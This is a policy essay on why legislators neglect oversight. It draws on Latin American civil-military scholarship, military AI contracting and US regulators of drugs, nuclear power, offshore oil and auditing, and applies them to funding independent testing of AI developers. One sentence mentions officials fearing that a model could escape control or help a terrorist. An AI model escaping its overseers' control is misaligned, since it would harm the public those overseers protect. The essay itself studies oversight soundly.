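Feaver's model explains how civilians try to control the military when they care about doing so. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas (2007), in *Attention Deficits*, asked why many Latin American politicians paid little attention to defence policy after the region's return to democracy, even though they thought hard about how to prevent coups. By defence policy, they meant planning for the oversight, organisation, training, deployment and funding of the armed forces.

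A president can prevent coups with little staff or expertise by dividing the officers, buying some off and containing the rest. Defence policy, by contrast, needs civilian specialists, institutions to employ them, and politicians who stay interested for years. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas argued that politicians did what was needed to prevent coups, then neglected defence policy once the danger had receded. They considered this neglect rational and gave three causes for it.

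History was one reason Latin American politicians neglected defence. After independence, the region's armies mostly fought internal rivals, and force significantly changed the borders of Central and South American states only six times. Between the 1880s and 1939, French and German training missions gave officers a professional identity and a suspicion of civilian authority, and civilians increasingly left defence to them. The resulting small armies posed little threat to neighbouring countries, so politicians there could neglect defence too.

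A second cause was the low external threat, which let politicians ignore defence without much danger to their countries. Even fighting did little to change their minds. When Peru and Ecuador went to war in 1995, Ecuador's president appealed for outside mediation within a day, and the two sides reached a settlement in about three weeks. The war had exposed serious weaknesses, especially in the Peruvian forces, but neither government went on to develop a credible defence policy. They worked instead on settling the border permanently, and succeeded. It is hard to call this irresponsible, since diplomacy removed the danger that better armies would have guarded against, but it shows that even a war doesn't necessarily lead governments to build lasting capacity.

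The third cause was voter indifference. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas asked readers to imagine that Chile's armed forces stopped all patrols and training for a week. Probably nothing would happen. But if electricity and water failed for a week in every major city, the public would hold the responsible officials to account. Politicians can win support by filling potholes, but not by funding another year of defence when there is no apparent enemy.

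Defence can still win votes if it provides jobs, as it does in the United States. In 2005, civilian defence jobs accounted for 2.28 per cent of the workforce in the United States and 0.21 per cent in Argentina. Employees of private defence firms made up 1.7 per cent of registered voters in the United States, but only 0.02 per cent in Argentina and 0.01 per cent in Brazil. Soldiers were also too few to matter much, averaging less than 0.7 per cent of the electorate in the ten countries that let them vote.

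Party programmes reflected these incentives. Of the 398 proposals Peru's APRA party made for the 2006 election, 15 concerned defence, and none of those contained a concrete change. The two main Argentine parties didn't mention defence in their 2003 campaigns. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas examined parties in five countries and found detailed defence plans only from opposition parties in Chile and Mexico.

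Legislatures were no better at oversight. Defence committees in thirteen countries mostly approved troop movements, dealt with promotions and pensions, and conferred medals. They couldn't see itemised defence budgets and had no auditors to examine military accounts. Finance ministries or, more often, the armed services themselves did what little budgetary oversight there was.

Few legislators stayed long enough to learn the subject. Many hoped a party leader, a governor or the president would give them their next job, and parties handed out committee seats as rewards. In the US House of Representatives, by contrast, about 90 per cent of members seek re-election and 90 per cent of those succeed, so they have reason to learn about a policy that can bring money to their districts.

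This evidence is mostly descriptive. It shows that incentives and attention were both weak, but the countries varied too little to show how much each cause contributed. The American comparison is also less encouraging than it looks. A legislator who studies defence to win contracts for her district has a reason not to be too hard on the contractors. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, thought that American civilian leaders reflected on civil-military relations even less than officers did. Defence jobs evidently lead legislators to pay attention to defence spending, but not necessarily to civilian control of the military.

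### What moved the exceptions

Argentina, Chile and El Salvador had well-developed defence planning by regional standards. In Argentina and Chile, civilians ran the defence ministry and employed civilian experts. All three countries had been through extreme internal conflict, but so had Guatemala and Peru, where politicians still neglected defence. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas concluded that politicians in the three exceptions had also found a use for their armed forces. By sending troops to peacekeeping missions and international coalitions, they could repair reputations damaged by their "dirty wars". These diplomatic benefits sustained the interest in defence that the conflicts had first prompted.

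Central European politicians had a similar reason after the Cold War. NATO required new members to restructure their defences, most voters wanted to join, and the alliance offered favourable terms for sharing costs. Latin American governments had no comparable reward to gain.

In *Civilians and the Military in Latin America*, Bruneau (2013) objected that scholars of the region studied only whether civilians controlled the armed forces, when they should also ask whether the forces could carry out their missions effectively. He argued that building institutions is necessary but not sufficient for effectiveness. He compared Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia, and attributed the differences among them to the incentives of civilian elites, who in Chile and Colombia had recognised serious threats to national security and defence.

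Bruneau agrees with Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas about Chile but not about Argentina, which the earlier study counted among its exceptions. They probably disagree because they address different questions. A government can build a civilian ministry because it fears its own officers, and still not care much whether the army can fight. With only four countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of a recognised threat from the effects of other things Chile and Colombia may have in common.

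*Civilian control of the armed forces in Latin America* (2026) finds that civilian inattention to the military persists even in the region's most stable and prosperous democracies, such as Chile, where it is the main remaining problem. Smaller countries on drug-trafficking routes face more immediate dangers from organised crime, and in other countries elected populists have eroded democracy while the military stayed quiet. Since inattention persists in Chile even after it recognised serious threats and built institutions, officials may need a continuing reason to maintain those institutions.

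Brazil has better data on what politicians do when they have no such reason. *Tracking the Attention Deficit* (Pimenta, Rey and Brasil, 2025) counts defence bills, laws, constitutional amendments and appropriations from 1988 to 2019. The number of proposals rose significantly, particularly after the creation of a defence ministry in 1999 and several reforms that strengthened Congress, but the share that became law stayed low. The defence budget also grew substantially between 2000 and 2019, but this growth did not correlate with the amount or variety of legislative activity.

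The name "attention deficit" is therefore slightly misleading. Brazilian legislators did pay attention to defence in ways that took little effort, such as bills and hearings, and their committees held 68 public hearings on it between 1995 and 2004. But they lacked follow-through and staff. According to earlier research that Pimenta and colleagues cite, the Senate's advisory service had only one defence expert, a retired general.

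The budget finding also applies to AI, although the Brazilian study does not make this connection. A government can fund its army without funding the people who oversee it. Likewise, it can spend heavily on AI, and even on AI research inside the state, without hiring anyone to test the developers' models.

### Which causes carry over to AI

Voters rarely see oversight of AI developers, just as they rarely see oversight of the military. If CAISI's staff stopped testing models for a week, very few voters would notice. Latin American voters gave little thought to any aspect of defence, whereas Americans do notice AI, but they notice it in the form of chatbots and don't see the inspections.

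Jobs may further discourage legislators from overseeing AI developers. An oversight body employs few people, while developers and the data centres they rely on can employ many in one district. A legislator who takes up AI because of those jobs could become well informed about the industry but dependent on it, like a member of an American defence committee.

Neglect of military oversight in Latin America was fairly stable because the armies were too weak to threaten anyone. AI developers, however, keep improving their models whether or not legislators take an interest, so officials who neglect oversight fall further behind each year. But members of Congress stay in office much longer than most Latin American legislators did, so they have time to build expertise if they want it.

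The low-threat explanation is the least certain to apply to AI, because "threat" can mean two things. A capable army could help meet the threats that Chilean and Colombian elites recognised. With AI, an official who worries mainly about China may see developers as the country's defenders and want to help them move faster. An official who worries mainly that a model will escape control or help a terrorist sees developers as a source of the danger. Both could call AI a serious threat to national security, but only the second has a strong reason to pay for testers. Officials' statements that AI is dangerous are therefore weak evidence about whether they will support oversight, unless they specify the danger.

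Even an official who fears AI developers may not build the capacity to oversee them. The closest equivalent in Latin America is fear of a coup, and politicians there responded with inexpensive ways of managing military officers. A president who worries about AI could similarly call a few chief executives, get voluntary promises from them, and threaten anyone who refuses. This might work for a while, but he still wouldn't know whether their models were safe.

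### A company is not an agent of the state

The state creates an army, pays for it, chooses its commanders and gives it orders, but does none of this with an AI developer. In Feaver's terms, a developer can shirk only once it has a duty to the public, so legislators have to create that duty before anyone can monitor whether the developer meets it. Many of Feaver's tools are also unavailable, because a minister can't promote a cautious engineer to run a private company or court-martial a reckless one.

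The remaining tools are inspections, fines, lawsuits, restrictions on sales, and the government's own purchases. These also deter a developer only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and a 50 per cent chance of being penalised once caught, the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter it.

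Developers can also weaken enforcement in advance. Military officers have political influence too, and Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, notes that prominent retired officers increasingly endorse political candidates. But unlike an army, a company can finance election campaigns. It can also lobby for lower fines, fewer inspectors or a friendlier enforcement office. If these efforts halved the chance of a penalty after detection, the fine in the example would have to double to $800 million to keep the expected penalty the same.

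Companies are easier to control than armies in one respect, because they can't stage a coup or arrest officials, and courts can enforce judgments against them. A government that punishes a developer still risks losing its donations, its investment and perhaps its services, and losing the services could hurt. But officials have a weaker excuse for not punishing developers than for not punishing generals.

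### Private experts whom the state needs

Military contractors are a closer comparison to AI developers than soldiers are, because they are also companies with dangerous expertise. Bruneau turned to them in *Patriots for Profit* (2011), which covers contractors and the military in American national security. Brooks writes that since 2001 contractors have guarded bases and convoys, trained local forces, staffed detention facilities and maintained weapons. Some worked for the Defense Department, others for the CIA or the State Department.

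Brooks argues that contractors often obscured the nature and purpose of government activity and let the executive branch evade checks by Congress and the courts. So politicians may neglect oversight because weak oversight is useful to them. The same could be true of AI if an administration wanted a developer's help with something it preferred not to explain to Congress.

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, apply this reasoning to AI. A state that wants to use private expertise benefits from highly competent companies, but such companies are hard to control. Tighter control makes them less independent and efficient, so the state can't maximize both competence and control. The balance it chooses depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense its rivalry with other states is.

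Johansen and Kruck tested their theory on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They found a different form of control in each of four periods.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Joint projects with companies (1990s) | Expertise built inside the state (mid to late 2010s) |
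| **Strong technological change** | Voluntary guidelines and few rules (2000s to mid-2010s) | Binding rules with monitoring and sanctions (early 2020s) |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much as China on defence, and neither the rivalry nor the technology put much pressure on officials. As private AI expertise grew in the 2000s, the government let companies largely regulate themselves. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme showed one drawback of this approach. The Army treated its main contractor, Boeing, more like a partner than a supplier, and defence officials had difficulty overseeing a company with a better, more skilled workforce. The Army eventually cancelled the programme.

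By 2015 American defence spending was only 3.7 times China's. Officials tried to build expertise inside the state, and in 2018 the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. But private companies were better able to compete for talent. In the early 2020s the government came to rely more on companies while imposing stricter rules on them, including a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China. These shifts don't match changes in the governing party, since the effort to build state expertise began under President Obama and peaked under President Trump.

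The theory fits the four periods, perhaps too neatly. Johansen and Kruck had to judge whether change and rivalry were moderate or strong in each period, and some of their judgments are debatable. They class the late 2010s as a time of moderate technological change, largely because patenting had levelled off. Yet researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017.

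"Control" in this account is also narrower than public oversight. The government wanted companies to supply reliable weapons and keep technology away from rivals. A state can be very strict about both while taking little interest in whether a chatbot is safe for the public.

The theory would predict binding rules in 2026, given rapid progress and intense rivalry. CAISI's voluntary testing looks more like the lax approach of the 2000s, but the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models looks like hard regulation. This combination fits a government that puts more effort into controlling who gets a technology than into ensuring it is safe. The case isn't a strict test of the theory, because the theory concerns military innovation.

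The trade-off adds a political risk that Latin American politicians didn't face. Nobody in Chile feared that a defence auditor would make the country lose a technological race. An American legislator who supports a power to delay models may be blamed if a Chinese company gets ahead, even if the delay had nothing to do with it. Johansen and Kruck assume that control reduces competence, but this may not be true of every kind of oversight. A skilled outside tester who finds a flaw before release can save a developer from an expensive failure.

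### The state as customer

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how the armed forces could use the company's models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

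In this dispute, Anthropic was a supplier refusing a customer's terms, and it wanted tighter limits on the technology than the government did. Its refusal broke no duty to the public, so the dispute is a poor example of shirking, with the Pentagon as principal and Anthropic as agent. The dispute shows that officials will accept some political damage to confront a developer when they want something from it, but not that they will do so to make its models safer.

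The Pentagon needed no new statute, appropriation or staff of model testers to threaten Anthropic's business. An oversight body could use the same kind of leverage if, for example, the government bought only models that had passed an independent test. But the threat is weaker when the government can't easily replace the product, and it works only on companies that want government business. Someone would also still have to pay for the testers.

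The military can also depend on private companies. Brooks points out that the American military relies on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, for communications that include Army command-and-control systems. During the war in Ukraine, Musk declined to provide the service in Crimea for a planned Ukrainian attack. Brooks argues more broadly that scholars of civil-military relations wrongly assume that only the military can coerce on a large scale, when private companies and very rich individuals now can too.

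Brooks also warns that civilian control of the military doesn't guarantee democracy or human rights. In 2025 President Trump dismissed senior officers he considered insufficiently loyal, and she observes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military". Legislators may have a similar worry about AI. Even if they want developers under firm control, those who distrust the president have a reason to deny an oversight body strong powers over developers unless the law also limits how the president can use those powers.

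## Case histories: drugs, nuclear power, offshore oil and finance

American officials once left drug makers, offshore drillers and auditors largely to police themselves, but now regulate all three with inspectors, licences and fines. These are private companies, as AI developers are, and their regulators have long budget records.

In the best-known cases, a disaster came shortly before a new law. But nuclear power got a separate regulator without a deadly accident at a commercial reactor, and some of the largest data breaches in history have not led the United States to create a federal privacy agency.

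### Drugs: two bills that were waiting for a disaster

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began in 1862 as a single chemist in the Department of Agriculture (Swann, *FDA's Origin*). By the 1930s, most people involved agreed that the 1906 drug law was obsolete (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety or forbid them to sell poisonous ones. A bill to replace it had languished in Congress for five years, according to an FDA history.

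In September and October 1937, more than 100 people in 15 states died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for streptococcal infections. The manufacturer's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the elixir, and they and local officials recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had the authority to seize it only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

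President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. Companies now had to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

Other drugs had killed people under the old law before the elixir did. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol had been causing deaths and blindness for years, and that patients had also died of liver damage from cinchophen. Those deaths had not been enough to get the bill passed. The elixir, a single company's product, killed many people within weeks, a large number of them children. The timing was also better, since legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937. It is hard to tell whether the timing or the pattern of deaths mattered more.

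In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on drugs because he thought patients were paying too much and being misled by advertisements. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he later said his bill was losing momentum by July 1962, when he told the press about thalidomide. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Its American manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors while it waited for approval. Congress unanimously passed a revised bill that October.

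Even after the thalidomide disaster, Kefauver's price controls did not make it into the final law, according to an anniversary history by the FDA. The law instead included provisions that the agency had drafted to prevent another such disaster. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The agency also gained the power to set manufacturing standards and was required to inspect factories regularly, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains.

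Thalidomide is a partial exception to the rule that nobody gets credit for preventing an accident. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the drug because the safety data were inadequate. She became famous for this and stood near President Kennedy as he signed the 1962 drug safety law. But people could see what she had prevented only because the drug had caused birth defects in other countries. An AI tester who holds back a dangerous model would be unlikely to have such clear evidence unless another country released a similar model.

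### Why drug companies agreed to pay their regulator

Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA was slow to object. After the law changed that year, it had to wait for approval, so a shortage of FDA reviewers cost it money. In 1983 reviews took more than three years, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (2020). Drug companies therefore had a reason to want the FDA to have more staff.

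Drug companies opposed user fees for most of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration proposed them, because they suspected that the government would cut the FDA's appropriation by the same amount. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 dealt with this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes the "triggers" that allow the FDA to collect fees only if its appropriation for the same work stays above an inflation-adjusted minimum. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to meet certain goals, such as finishing a review by a deadline.

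Fees covered 7 per cent of the drug review programme's costs in fiscal 1993 and 75 per cent in 2023. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports that the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The FDA's other programmes rely on fees to very different degrees. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Growth and shares are calculated from those figures, without adjusting for inflation.

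| FDA programme | Budget, 2021 | Budget, 2026 | Growth | Share from fees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | $628 million | $914 million | 46% | 50% |
| Human drugs | $1,997 million | $2,498 million | 25% | 73% |
| Human foods | $1,110 million | $1,185 million | 7% | 1% |
| Tobacco | $682 million | $688 million | 1% | 100% |

The drug and device programmes grew several times as fast as the food programme, which depends on taxpayers. Workload may explain some of the difference, but all the growth in the drug programme came from fees, since its appropriation fell slightly, from $689 million to $685 million. Tobacco companies pay for all of their regulation, yet that budget hardly grew. Congress never has to renew tobacco fees, but unlike drug fees, they don't rise with inflation and workload, so they can lose value every year.

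The FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires every five years, which gives companies a say in how the agency works. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its review goals with the industry, whose fees help pay the reviewers. Patient groups and academics, who don't pay fees, can comment. Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged, and legislators usually regard the renewal as "must pass" because so much of the agency depends on it. The current authority ends on 30 September 2027, and the next agreement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

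The fees may make reviewers less careful. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2005. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected results: 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. Drugs counted as having a severe problem if they received the strongest type of warning label or left the market.

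These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can matter. Carpenter's original figures were 14 and 3 per cent, and he revised them after the FDA found mistakes. He and his colleagues published a further study in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Using a cleaned data set, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency, but that is no reason to dismiss the reanalysis.

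Even if Carpenter is right, his result concerns deadlines more than fees. A reviewer rushing to meet a deadline may miss something whether taxpayers or companies pay her salary. Fees and deadlines came together in 1992 because companies wanted faster reviews in return for paying, but a legislature could adopt fees without promising deadlines.

Faster reviews also help patients. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and put the losses at 56,000 at most. That upper bound is based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, so it would miss harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

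The share of new approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials (the main studies of whether a drug works) also fell, from 80.6 per cent in 1995–1997 to 52.8 per cent in 2015–2017, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*. Fees may have contributed, but drugs for rare diseases also became much more common over the period, and large trials are harder to run when there are few patients. Overall, there is strong evidence that fees made reviews faster, but the evidence that they made drugs less safe is disputed.

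ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions in 2025, nearly 20 per cent of the workforce. The FDA's appropriation stayed at about $3.58 billion that year, and its fee income rose. The triggers protect the agency's funding from cuts by Congress, but they did not stop the administration from dismissing its staff. One division that answered safety questions from doctors and the public lost 75 to 90 per cent of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*.

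### Nuclear power: a separate regulator without a deadly accident

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy defended this arrangement for two decades. Critics said the commission was too eager to see reactors built. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts questioned the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

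When the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, President Nixon wanted one agency to develop new sources of energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories were an obvious place to start. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved them to a new research agency and gave the commission's regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Supporters of nuclear power could accept this because they hoped a more credible regulator would reassure the public and make plants easier to license. Critics who wanted a separate regulator got one partly because officials who wanted more energy had their own reason to break up the commission.

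The NRC inherited strong powers. No company can build or run a reactor without an NRC licence, and the commission can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, but the commission tightened its rules on equipment and training and made more use of inspectors who work permanently at the plants.

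Taxpayers at first paid for nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) work. Congress introduced larger fees in budget laws of the 1980s, and in 1990 it told the NRC to recover about 100 per cent of its budget from the companies it licensed. Congress did so mainly to reduce the federal deficit, so a legislature may adopt fee funding without a particular interest in safety. Later laws excluded some activities from the requirement, but reactor owners still pay most of the NRC's budget, which is more than $900 million a year.

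Reactor owners must pay the NRC's fees, and they don't negotiate review goals with it as drug companies do with the FDA. They can still complain to Congress, which sets the commission's total budget. In the 2000s the NRC hired many people to handle an expected increase in new reactors, most of which were never built. Its staff fell from about 4,000 in 2010 to fewer than 3,000 in 2024, and a 2019 law capped the yearly fee for an operating reactor. Some of this was reasonable, since there was less to license.

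More recently, officials of both parties have wanted new reactors, partly to supply electricity to data centres. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 to 2, lowered fees for companies developing advanced designs. It also required the NRC to state in its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, cut staff, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The 1974 law is still in force, but the regulator again has instructions to help the industry grow.

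### Offshore oil: a reorganisation without a statute

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, sold leases for offshore drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and inspected their rigs. A strict safety decision could reduce the revenue the service was supposed to raise. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in one of the service's revenue offices had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company employees. Officials disciplined some staff but left the agency intact. Since the 1990s the service had considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but had kept adoption voluntary.

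On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for nearly three months, and anyone could watch it on live video from the sea floor. The Interior Department had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up. One new office collected the revenue, another managed leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs. He also suspended deepwater drilling for several months, and the department made safety management systems compulsory. Congress paid for more inspections by letting the department collect $62 million in inspection fees in fiscal 2012, up from $10 million in 2010. The safety bureau's budget of roughly $200 million came mostly from appropriations and payments that the companies already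 owed.

Salazar did all this under existing laws. The House passed a broader offshore drilling bill in July 2010 by 209 to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. By the time of the House vote, the company had capped the well and the midterm elections were a few months away.

A secretary can undo changes that an earlier secretary made alone. The Obama administration issued detailed rules on well control in 2016, the Trump administration relaxed them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. In 2025 the Interior Department loosened a limit on pressure differences between the reservoirs that a company may tap through one well. Each administration had technical arguments for its changes. The agency structure set up after the spill has lasted better than the rules, perhaps because few voters or companies care how an agency is organised once it is running.

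### Finance: money from outside the yearly budget

In 2000 Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to stop accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard against him, members of Congress wrote in their support, and he settled for a weaker rule. The profession's own watchdog, the Public Oversight Board, depended on an accountants' trade body for funding. The board wanted to carry out special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on auditor independence, but that same year the trade body refused to pay for them.

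The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for other services. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, but the prospects of a tougher Senate version were uncertain. In June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had improperly accounted for $3.8 billion in expenses. Within three weeks the Senate passed its bill 97 to 0, and the President signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act by the end of July.

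The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects them and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The licensed private auditors in the Great American AI Act would also need oversight, and the board is the closest precedent for it. A levy on public companies, later extended to stockbrokers, pays for nearly all of the board's budget, and audit firms pay very little. The SEC approves the budget and appoints the board's members.

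Congress also authorised $776 million for the SEC itself in fiscal 2003, far more than the agency had been getting, and eventually appropriated about $716 million. After a scandal this large, appropriators provided most of the authorised amount, which they often don't do.

The audit board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. That year House Republicans tried to abolish it and move its work to the SEC through a tax and spending bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill. The SEC then pushed out the board's chair and approved a board budget of about $362 million for 2026.

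Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau even more protection on paper. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been able to ban unfair mortgage lending since 1994 but made little use of this power until 2008. Regulators responsible for bank soundness tended to see consumer protection as secondary. That changed after millions of families lost their homes in the financial crisis. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 put consumer protection into one bureau, which can write rules, examine large banks and sue lenders.

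The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through annual appropriations from Congress. Its director requests what the bureau needs, up to a cap originally set at 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses and adjusted for inflation. Supporters chose this arrangement because they expected the banks to lobby appropriators. Opponents argued that it was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 by seven votes to two.

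The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding arrangement failed in February 2025, when its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that he needed no money for the next quarter. He also ordered employees to stop most of their work, and the administration then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of some 1,700 staff, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent. In November the Justice Department argued that the Fed had no earnings to transfer because it was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected this argument in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

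### Data breaches and the problem of counting only successes

In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax revealed that hackers had stolen personal data, including many Social Security numbers, on about 147 million Americans. In 2015 the federal government disclosed the theft of records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

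After Equifax's 2017 data breach, its former chief executive testified to four congressional committees in a single week, and members of both parties criticised him severely. Congress made credit freezes free. Democrats introduced bills to create a privacy agency in 2019 and 2020, but Congress did not pass them. A more modest privacy bill, to be enforced mainly by the existing Federal Trade Commission, cleared a House committee by 53 to 2 in 2022 but never came to a floor vote. In 2019 the commission had about 40 people working on privacy and data security.

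One explanation is that the victims of a breach rarely know what harm it caused them. If somebody opens a fraudulent account in your name, you can't easily tell whether the thief got your details from Equifax or from another company. Existing authorities could also punish the companies, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override California's stricter one and whether individuals could sue. Preemption of state law later caused trouble for AI bills as well.

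The data breaches led states to act. All 50 now require companies to tell people about breaches, and California's voters created a privacy agency in 2020. But the breaches did not lead to a new federal agency, as a list of past disasters would suggest they should have.

Such a list includes only the disasters that led to laws. Suppose that eight out of 100 disasters each led to a law, and that two other laws passed without a disaster. Then 80 per cent of the laws would have followed a disaster, even though only 8 per cent of disasters led to a law. To find out whether disasters make such laws more likely, one would also have to know how often similar laws pass in years without a disaster.

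The timing within each case is better evidence. Kefauver's bill was losing momentum before the news about thalidomide and passed unanimously three months later. The Senate's audit bill likewise moved much faster after WorldCom. The same legislators were considering much the same bills, so the disaster probably made a difference. But in both cases somebody had already drafted a bill and a committee had studied the problem. Officials who want to use a future AI incident would benefit from having a bill ready, although the many deaths before the elixir suggest they could wait a long time.

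### Which way of paying lasts

The Congressional Research Service observed in an earlier history, *The Food and Drug Administration*, that presidential administrations had been the main advocates for the FDA's budget. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations is in trouble if its strongest supporter turns against it. Fees and independent funding are supposed to reduce this risk, and they do spare legislators some difficult choices.

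| Source of money | Does it spare officials a yearly budget fight? | Leverage for the industry | What a hostile government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation (FDA food programme) | No | Lobbying appropriators | Can propose less money every year |
| Fees renewed every five years (FDA drug programme) | Partly, because Congress still sets the total each year | Negotiates the review goals | Dismissed staff while fees rose |
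| Compulsory fees (NRC) | Partly, for the same reason | Lobbies Congress for lower fees | Dismissed a commissioner and ordered staff cuts |
| Levy on companies that use audits (audit board) | Yes | Little for the audit firms, which pay little | Replaced the chair and cut the budget |
| Transfer from the central bank (consumer bureau) | Yes | None through payment | Requested no money, then lowered the cap |

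None of these arrangements fully protected a regulator from a hostile administration. A committee can refuse to fund an agency that relies on appropriations, but even a bureau with guaranteed money can fail if its director doesn't request the money or no staff are left to spend it. Independent funding therefore moves control over funding from legislators to whoever appoints the agency's head, which makes it more useful against threats from Congress or lobbyists than against threats from the president.

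Courts slowed the dismissals at the consumer bureau, and the statutes behind all these regulators remain in force. A later government can rebuild an agency much faster than it can pass a new law, but the experienced staff who left may not return.

Fees would be an attractive way to fund AI oversight because developers are rich and CAISI's budget is small. A levy that raised $100 million a year would be ten times that budget, and legislators could say that taxpayers paid nothing. But because there are few developers, the regulator would depend more heavily on each one than the FDA does on a single drug application. Drug companies are expected to pay about $1.64 billion in prescription drug fees in fiscal 2027, so the $4.3 million fee for one application would be about 0.3 per cent of the total. If five AI developers shared a levy equally, each would pay 20 per cent. A regulator might hesitate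 to block a company's model if doing so risked a fifth of its income.

Three changes would reduce this risk. The law could require developers to pay the levy every year, as reactor owners do, even if they submit no models. It could also charge large companies that buy AI services, much as the audit board's levy charges companies that use audits. It could adjust the levy for inflation so that it doesn't lose value as the tobacco fee has. Each change would make the levy more contested, because more companies would have to pay it or companies would have less chance to bargain over it.

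### How AI compares with each industry

AI oversight has something in common with all of these cases, though it doesn't match any of them closely.

| | Visible victims before the reform | Did the overseer also promote the industry? | A few large firms? | Foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes, many of them children | No | No | Little |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | None from a commercial reactor | Yes | Fairly few | Strong |
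| Offshore oil, 2010 | Yes, and a visible spill | Yes | Few in deep water | Some, over energy imports |
| Auditing, 2002 | Yes, workers and investors | The profession oversaw itself | Yes | Little |
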